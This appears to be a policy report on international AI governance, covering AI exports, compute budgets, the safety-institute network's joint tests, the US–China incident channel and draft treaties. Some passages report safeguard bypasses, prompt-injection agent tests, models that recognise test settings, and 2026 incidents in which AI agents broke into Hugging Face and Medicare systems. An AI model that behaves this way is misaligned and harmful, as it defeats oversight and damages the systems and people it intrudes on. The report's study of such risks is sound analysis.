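The American AI Exports Program helps US companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". Companies submitted 78 applications, and the department named the first 33 winning consortia on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will present the consortia's packages for foreign buyers to choose from. The consortia get priority in export reviews and in referrals for government finance.

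The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the main conditions. Every package must cover hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. The consortium may not include a supplier or local partner based in or controlled by a "country of concern", such as China, or use an open-weight model from one. The government does not guarantee finance or an export licence, and companies can choose whether to offer training.

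A ministry with few engineers might welcome a single supplier responsible for the whole system, but it still has to pay for it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the AI exports programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The companies would prefer rich customers. In November the United States also agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

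The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. An exporter would therefore need a licence to supply a public university in Brazil with chips for its own cluster, but an American cloud company could import the same chips without one and rent them to the university. The rule protects against smuggling but also pushes these countries towards renting computing power.

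Chinese open-weight models come with far fewer conditions. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under a free licence that lets anyone run it, alter it and sell products based on it, and Alibaba has used similar terms for many of its Qwen models. However, the developers have no obligation to support a ministry that uses their models, and the doubts about censorship and future versions that apply to WAICO also apply here.

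A government can easily combine the two routes by running a Chinese model on American chips, although no American package would offer that combination.

### What $5 million a year could buy

The calculation below is for a hypothetical low-income country of 20 million people that can spend $5 million a year on AI, or 25 cents per person. Chile is spending about $5 million on the supercomputer that will train future versions of Latam-GPT, Euronews reports. The calculation assumes that $5 million buys a cluster of 100 Nvidia H200 chips, the type that AI Singapore used, and that the cluster lasts four years.

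Buying a national cluster works out at $1.25 million a year. Electricity might add $250,000, and engineers, repairs and networking another $1 million, so the budget could support two such clusters, or 200 chips. Running continuously, they would provide 1.75 million chip-hours a year.

**Cloud access.** Amazon charged about $5 an hour for each H200 chip in January 2026, so $5 million would rent 1 million chip-hours. The government could instead buy answers from a hosted model. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 launched in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer would cost about a third of a cent.

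Running an open-weight model on ten rented servers with eight chips each would cost $3.5 million, leaving $1.5 million for staff and language data. The estimate assumes that each server can generate 5,000 tokens a second and is busy 30 per cent of the time, since few people ask questions at night.

| Use of the budget | What it buys each year | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| National cluster | Up to 1.75 million chip-hours | Power cuts and idle chips; $10 million needed at the start |
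| Rented chips | 1 million chip-hours | Higher prices; no equipment left afterwards |
| Hosted model | 1.4 billion short answers, or 71 per person | The supplier or its government ends access |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | 950 million short answers, or 47 per person, plus staff and data | Too few engineers to keep it running |

Prices change fast, so the totals will go out of date sooner than the comparison between the options. The cluster is cheaper than renting only if its chips are busy more than 57 per cent of the time. That is difficult for one small country with an unreliable grid, but several neighbours sharing a cluster might manage it. The hosted model gives the most answers for the money, but the 71 answers per person would fall to 14 if it split the national language into five times as many tokens. It would also be poor value, however low its price, if it wrote the language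 badly.

For most such countries a mixture makes more sense. Judging by AI Singapore's figures, training its larger model took around 8,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $43,000 at Amazon's price. That excludes failed experiments, salaries and data collection, but computing is probably a small part of the cost of adapting a model to a language. The country could rent two servers for an open-weight model ($700,000), pay for one such adaptation, and award twelve language grants of the size Masakhane offers ($3 million). That would leave about $1.25 million for engineers and for using hosted models on the hardest tasks.

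### Wider access and misuse

If more people have access to capable AI, some of them will misuse it. The danger is clearest in cybersecurity, because a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can help a criminal find the same flaws. Fortune (2026) describes a fear that criminal groups and hostile governments will gain these abilities before most organisations have improved their defences.

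Open weights make the problem harder because users can remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a large Llama model with less than $200 of further training. Some safeguards are weak to begin with. A US government testing centre reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

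Supporters of wider access reply that governments can share some kinds of AI and withhold others. A model that recognises crop disease or transcribes Swahili would barely help someone build a weapon, and many of the most useful public services need nothing more powerful. A country that does need an advanced general model can use one on the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them.

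Hosting also lets a developer choose who gets a model first. Anthropic and OpenAI have given vetted security firms and operators of critical infrastructure early access to some cyber models, so they can fix weaknesses before others exploit them. This is a sensible precaution, but it could leave poorer countries worse protected if few of their banks and hospitals get early access. Hosted access also depends on the developer's government. After the US government lifted its brief export controls on two Anthropic models in mid-2026, the rules for future releases were still unclear, Fortune (2026) reported.

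Developers can also build some protection into open weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a question. The method is less promising for preventing cyberattacks, because a model needs much the same knowledge to attack software as to repair it.

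Concern about misuse is a weak reason not to share language data, tests or small specialised models. A model with better Swahili would help a fraudster write to victims, but it would also be better at recognising dangerous requests in Swahili. Regional models such as Latam-GPT also add little risk, because anyone could already download the models they are based on. A cluster of 200 chips is much too small to train a model that competes with the leading ones, but it could run a dangerous model that someone else had released.

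The objection about misuse is strongest against new open-weight models at the frontier of AI capability and against very large exports of chips, which a buyer could rent to customers the seller would not have approved. The November rule is meant to control such rentals by requiring licences for foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Both kinds of sharing happen mainly for commercial and strategic reasons. Development funds could support language grants and small computing clusters, which are among the safest ways to spread AI, so fear of misuse is a poor reason not to pay into those funds.

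## The international network of AI safety institutes

Arguments about misuse depend on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes to find out. Since November 2024 these institutes have worked together in an international network with a narrow mandate to compare and improve ways of testing advanced AI. The network has no founding treaty and cannot give orders to companies or its own members.

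Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Institutes usually get access to the models they test by agreement with the developer, sometimes before release. Specialists in subjects such as virology or hacking write the test tasks. Engineers then run the model on these tasks with different instructions and tools, because a badly prepared test can make a capable model look harmless. Other staff try to get past the model's safeguards. The institute tells the developer what it found and may publish a summary, but in most countries it has no power to delay a release. The EU's member of the network, the AI Office, is unusual because it also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

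### Ten members, without China

The network grew out of a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and they were the same in July 2026. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not become members, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

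Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence", because it had attended Bletchley. China had not signed the Seoul statement, and in 2024 it had no single institute to represent it. A group of Chinese research bodies launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but China has still not joined the network. Rivalry is probably a larger reason than the lack of an institute. Tests for cyberattack and biological abilities come close to state secrets, and the US Commerce Department, which housed the American institute, also ran the chip controls against China. Members can test Chinese open-weight models, as the Americans did with DeepSeek's, but only after release.

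### From safety to measurement

The founding members agreed to work on safety research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting results, and involving other countries. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million for research, mainly on the dangers of AI-generated images, sound and text. The largest pledge for the first year was $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID, for work in its partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

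In June 2025 the US administration turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome regulation abroad, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Britain had already renamed its body the AI Security Institute. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents better testing mainly as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI.

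The new name helped keep the United States in the group, or at least did not drive it out. A government that had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement could still agree to make accurate measurements, which any future safety rule would need. But the American institute, which had helped lead the network's first joint test, did not take part in the next two.

| | Autumn 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
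|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); Britain (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and tricks to defeat safeguards | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking puzzles |
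| Languages | 14, for general knowledge only | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |

### One model, three scores

The pilot used easy, public tests because its purpose was to find out whether three governments would get the same results. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored Meta's Llama model at 89.9 per cent, while Britain scored it at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4. After exchanging code and records of the model's answers, the teams found that their software extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on how long the model could reason. Once Singapore had corrected for these differences, its score for the model rose to 96.2.

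The three teams got different scores on the reading test, and no correction could remove the difference. The test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The American team gave detailed instructions, told the model to reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples and got 77.5, and Britain gave basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3. None of these scores is wrong, because they describe the same model with different amounts of help, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains. If a treaty had set a limit of 80 on some dangerous ability, a gap like this would have put the same model above the limit in the American test and below it in the British one.

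### Safeguards in ten languages

In the pilot's general-knowledge test, Llama did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. The next exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), examined whether safeguards also weaken outside English. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the two models in English and these nine languages, and another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Native speakers then judged the answers too, and their verdicts determined the published scores. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

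On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time and the other 74 per cent. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, including Mandarin and Japanese as well as languages with little training data. They did worst against attempts to bypass their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

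The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 19 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often rated answers as acceptable because they opened with a warning, and missed the harmful instructions underneath. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The AI judge accepted the model's helpful reply because it included some advice about the law, but the human judge rejected it.

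Translation caused subtler problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which was judging the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models also tended to avoid a blunt no, which would be impolite, and this made refusals harder for a judge to count.

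This was safety work, but it needed the same native speakers and the same kind of data as the language projects in Africa and South-East Asia. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and released the data with Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software. A developer who wants a model to serve Kiswahili speakers can use the prompts, and so can a ministry choosing between models. The tests only find faults, and somebody else has to pay to fix them.

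### Agents that failed in two ways

The mid-2025 exercise tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some were openly criminal, some were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The institutes translated both the tasks and the tools, and an agent could fail just because a name had been changed in one but not the other.

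The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average, far below the scores for conversation. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or by using a tool incorrectly. In English, the agents failed to carry out around 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The low scores therefore partly reflect incompetence, and a more competent agent might be safer or might be better at fraud. A few agents also identified the test as a simulation. For example, one created a false identity as instructed, then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

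The AI judges did worse than before, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient.

Britain, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests to learn which settings affect the results. The choice of puzzles mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Repeating each puzzle more than about five times did little to reduce the uncertainty, so limiting repetition could save a small institute a good deal of money. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped, because one of the models mostly kept failing as it used the extra text. This may not hold for newer agents, which can work productively for much longer.

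### The Seoul meeting and the first guide

The network's latest known meeting took place in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members compared tools and discussed the difficulty of testing agents, which will be the main subject of their next guidance. They also completed their first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside organisations that test models.

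Much of the advice addresses problems found in the joint tests. Testers should score all answers in the same way, but they may adapt their instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. Following this advice would have made clear which of the three reading scores from 2024 was an estimate of the model's best performance, though the scores would still have differed. Testers who use an AI judge should check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

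The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how models tend to behave or how much they help a person do harm. Those are the tests that matter most for severe risks. It also offers no advice on interpreting results, so it can help two governments get the same score but not decide whether that score indicates too much danger. Agreement on this limited guide took twenty months from the pilot.

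### The International AI Safety Report

Velasco and colleagues count the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, among the summits' main early achievements. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, with 96 experts contributing. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. China nominated a panel member, so Chinese scientists take part in this work although their government is not a member of the network.

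More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. It covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects such as lost jobs. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also reports that models had become better at telling a test from real use, a problem that the UN's Scientific Panel raised again in July. Because a yearly report ages quickly in this field, the team had also published two short updates, one on AI's abilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

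The report sets out evidence and leaves policy to governments, whereas the UN's AI Advisory Body recommended new institutions. The UN's Scientific Panel has a similar restriction on recommending policy, but it covers a wider subject than Bengio's team.

This restraint lets governments that disagree about regulation support the same account of the evidence, though the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. Governments can also praise the report without acting on it. Less than three weeks after the 2026 edition appeared, they endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk.

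### Who has acted on the tests

Companies have fixed faults that individual institutes found. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Institutes sometimes test models in pairs. In 2024 the American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on a new Anthropic model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

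No company or government is known to have made a comparable decision because of the network's joint tests, which were poorly suited to prompting one. The institutes tested models that developers had already released, and in the later exercises they did not disclose which model got which score. They also said that methods mattered more to them than results. The EU's AI Office is the most likely route from the network's methods to binding rules, because it takes part in the tests and can apply what it learns when it enforces EU law.

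Confidentiality also limits what ten governments can do together. A realistic test of whether a model could help make a pathogen contains information that few governments would want to share. In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for such material. The larger group has therefore worked on fraud, piracy and public hacking puzzles, while the most sensitive tests have stayed with single institutes or close allies.

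Britain is a close US ally with one of the world's most experienced institutes, but its early access to the leading models has still depended on a decision in Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It had reversed the request by 11 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports.

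US testing has become harder for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the US testing centre, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Members of the network had agreed earlier in the year that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

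### Countries without an institute

Governments outside the network can use its guides and test data for free, along with the Singaporean and British testing software. A paper by France's institute may be especially useful to them. It advises testers with little money to identify which decision a test will inform, start with something cheap, and go further only if the first results justify it.

Members also have a say in what the institutes test. Kenya has no leading AI developer, but its specialists judged the Kiswahili answers, wrote ten fraud tasks for the agents and helped analyse the hacking results. Kenya is the only African member, and the network has no Latin American members. A ministry in Zambia or Peru with engineers to spare can run the public tests on a model it is thinking of buying, but it will see an unreleased model only if the developer allows it.

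## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

China does not belong to the ten-member network of safety institutes, but it made a bilateral arrangement with the United States in September 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel through which each government can warn the other about AI incidents. The channel's task is among the narrowest in international AI policy, while the dialogue could cover almost anything related to AI.

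### The incidents of summer 2026

The agreement followed a summer in which AI systems accessed computers without authorization. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel examined this case in its September brief.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards evidently could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

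In a less famous incident in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Neither target was Chinese, but if a runaway American agent had broken into a Chinese port's computers, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States and had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt warning might stop them from retaliating for an accident.

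### What Trump and Xi agreed

Economic officials have led the work on AI. In October 2025, Trump and Xi created two tracks for contact between senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the economic track, and the two countries' top diplomats lead the political one. Bessent and He handle AI as well as tariffs.

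The two sides made their first attempt at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. They signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

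On 20 September Bessent met He in Manhattan and proposed, more specifically, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that subject.

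Excluding chips probably made a quick agreement possible, since the two governments had been arguing about them for years. It also removed the best incentive the United States could offer. China would get American warnings and some credit for acting responsibly, which may be enough for it to agree to a telephone line but is unlikely to persuade it to limit its own developers.

Each government published its own account on 26 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh item. It announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

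The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers normally use it to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The White House said both sides had agreed on its term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if an official has to decide whether a fault in an ordinary model is an "SI incident".

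China's commerce ministry called the September talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, though their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Geneva talks did not lead to regular meetings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more encouraged by the working-level contacts than by the presidents' friendship, and thought these contacts could make the relationship more durable.

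### What a warning channel needs

In the example of the port, the American developer would have to notice that its agent had escaped and tell its government. An official there would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and, if so, send Beijing a description of the system and advice on how to recognise and stop it. Someone in Beijing would have to be on duty to receive the message, believe it and pass it to the people defending the port. The sender would also have to answer the defenders' questions. If any step is delayed over a weekend, the warning may arrive after the retaliation.

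The two countries already belong to a treaty that deals with a similar problem. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments concluded in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, has most of what the AI channel seems to lack:

| What a channel needs | Nuclear accident convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | A release of radioactive material that crosses a border, or may do so | No public definition |
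| Threshold for reporting | The release could affect radiological safety in another country | The US proposed "national security events"; no agreed threshold is public |
| Staff | Contact points that are available at all times | No public information |
| Time limit | Notification "forthwith" | Bessent has spoken of prompt alerts; no deadline is public |
| Duty to respond | The notifying country must answer questions promptly, as far as is practicable | No public rule |

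The governments may have settled some of these points in private. Keeping a threshold secret can be useful, since attackers could use a published one to work out how much they could do without setting off an alert. But there is no such reason to hide whether the channel is staffed around the clock. EconoTimes reported that in mid-November Bessent described the channel as something the countries were still establishing.

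In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the US–China incident channel with the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

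A duty to respond matters because a line is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two ministries had had a telephone link for years.

Even a well-run channel would face two harder problems. The first is that governments can pass on only what they know, and companies usually learn of an incident first. The channel therefore needs domestic rules that make developers report quickly. The second is trust, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent, and an honest government might have trouble proving that it was telling the truth. Technical evidence, such as records of what the agent had done, would help, but it might also reveal how the developer's best systems work. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests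 starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, which would be a sensible way to find out, before anything goes wrong, how much each side is willing to send.

### From the New York speech to Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides expected to establish the direct channel and to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences, and the plans included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

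Exchanging test methods could be the most useful item. The joint tests by safety institutes showed that three friendly governments could get quite different scores from the same model. American and Chinese scores would probably differ more, and each side would need to understand the other's methods before a warning that a model had "failed a safety test" meant much.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls again. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the leaders talked for about an hour about subjects from farm exports to Iran, and the disputes over AI chips remained. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured having at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according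 to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

The next day Bessent announced a more definite outcome, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. A general who approves an operation and then lets AI choose the targets might comply with it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

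China's official account is more cautious. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), it records Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but describes no specific mechanism agreed by the leaders. Until Beijing confirms the military understanding in similar words, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

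It is also unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place separately. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for it, so the leaders' hour of talks in Shenzhen may have taken its place. The leaders' next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Why Washington rejects global governance but accepts a channel

Two days after Bessent's proposal in Manhattan, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, but he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. The administration's argument is partly about sovereignty. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the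 United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The administration also argues that global rules would make Americans less safe by slowing their companies. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump would rely on ordinary law enforcement when AI causes harm. "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" he posted on the day he received Xi at the White House. He added that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

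The channel fits this public American position fairly well. It gives no other country a vote on American policy, creates no international staff, and leaves American companies free to train and release whatever they could before. As far as outsiders can tell, each government also decides for itself what to report, and it can presumably stop whenever it likes. Roytburg nevertheless sees a gap between the public position and the private diplomacy, and there is some tension, particularly between leaving AI exactly where it is and wanting "minimum guardrails".

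Bessent has also said that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. A government that believes this will see no contradiction in tightening chip controls three days before a summit on shared risks, but Beijing may well see one. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the new curbs among the things that could test the improved relationship. The governments' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials running the AI channel would also be fighting over tariffs, which is a good reason to give the channel its own permanent technical staff.

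### Whether two countries are enough

It makes sense to start with the United States and China because they have most of the computing power and most of the leading AI developers, and because a misunderstanding between their armed forces could kill more people than one between almost any other pair. Two governments can also agree faster than 193 and may share secrets that they would not disclose in a large meeting. The original Cold War hotline was considered useful even though it connected only Washington and Moscow. Some proposals would have the two countries agree to slow AI development, which would demand far more of them than warning each other about incidents.

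This argument is stronger for preventing an accidental war than for preventing every catastrophe. The two governments can restrain the companies that train the most powerful systems, but they cannot alone stop a criminal group elsewhere from misusing a model that anyone can download. The protocol they discussed in May was meant to deal with such groups, but it would need help from the countries where the groups operate.

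The more basic complaint from states outside the dialogue is that others will decide which risks they must live with. At the Security Council, Pakistan objected to safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. A bilateral warning channel does not deny anyone technology, but if the dialogue ever produced standards for which models are safe to export, other countries would have to accept standards they had no part in writing.

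In the Australian incident, an American company's model entered an Australian government service, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Canberra. The nuclear accident convention avoids this problem by requiring a government to notify every country that an accident may physically affect. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed going further in stages, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to check compliance, and then a global alert system.

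Washington and Beijing could promise now to warn any third country threatened by an incident. This would require no new organisation and would not limit what either country's companies may build, so it should be acceptable even to a government that rejects global governance.

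## Proposed treaties to limit the most advanced AI

The US–China warning channel leaves companies in both countries free to train any AI they like. Several groups have drafted agreements that would restrict this, because they fear that developers will soon build superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) without knowing how to control it. No government has adopted any of the drafts.

Some countries would lose a lot by joining a treaty. The United States would give up its lead, and China would give up its chance to overtake. Countries without leading developers have less to give up now, but they might never get to build a strong AI industry. Pausing alone would be worse than joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company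 would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Every country would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, including those that stayed outside a treaty, so each government has a reason to let others accept the limits. The drafts differ a lot in what else they offer countries that join.

### A ban, a pause, a cap and a licence

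Most of the proposals measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Suppose a company plans a model that will take 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as OpenAI used to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. A *cap* of 10²⁴ would forbid the project, whatever the model was for. A *pause* would forbid it until a set date, or until researchers had solved a specified problem. A *licence* would let the company proceed once it had convinced a regulator that the model would be safe. A *ban* on superintelligence might not affect the company, because someone would first have to decide that the model was likely to be superintelligent.

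Caps are the easiest of these to check, since inspectors can estimate operations from the number of chips and how long they run. But they are crude, because the same number of operations can produce a mediocre chatbot or, with better methods, a dangerous agent. A ban targets the danger itself, but officials would have to judge abilities that nobody has yet seen. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence by what its superhuman thinking would let it plan and carry out. Because that is hard to establish before someone builds it, drafters tend to combine several of these tools.

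### The compute cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early attempt at a full treaty text. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, possessing or using a system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Belfield's plan for an AI agency. People who built or used systems trained with more than 10²¹ operations would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and protection against theft. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing they used.

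The cap would be much harder to apply now. DeepSeek's freely available R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so governments would have to make people delete it. The text also defines an operation as a 32-bit calculation, but developers mostly train with shorter, less precise numbers, so a company could argue that most of its work did not count toward the cap. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", a lesson from nuclear arms control that also applies here.

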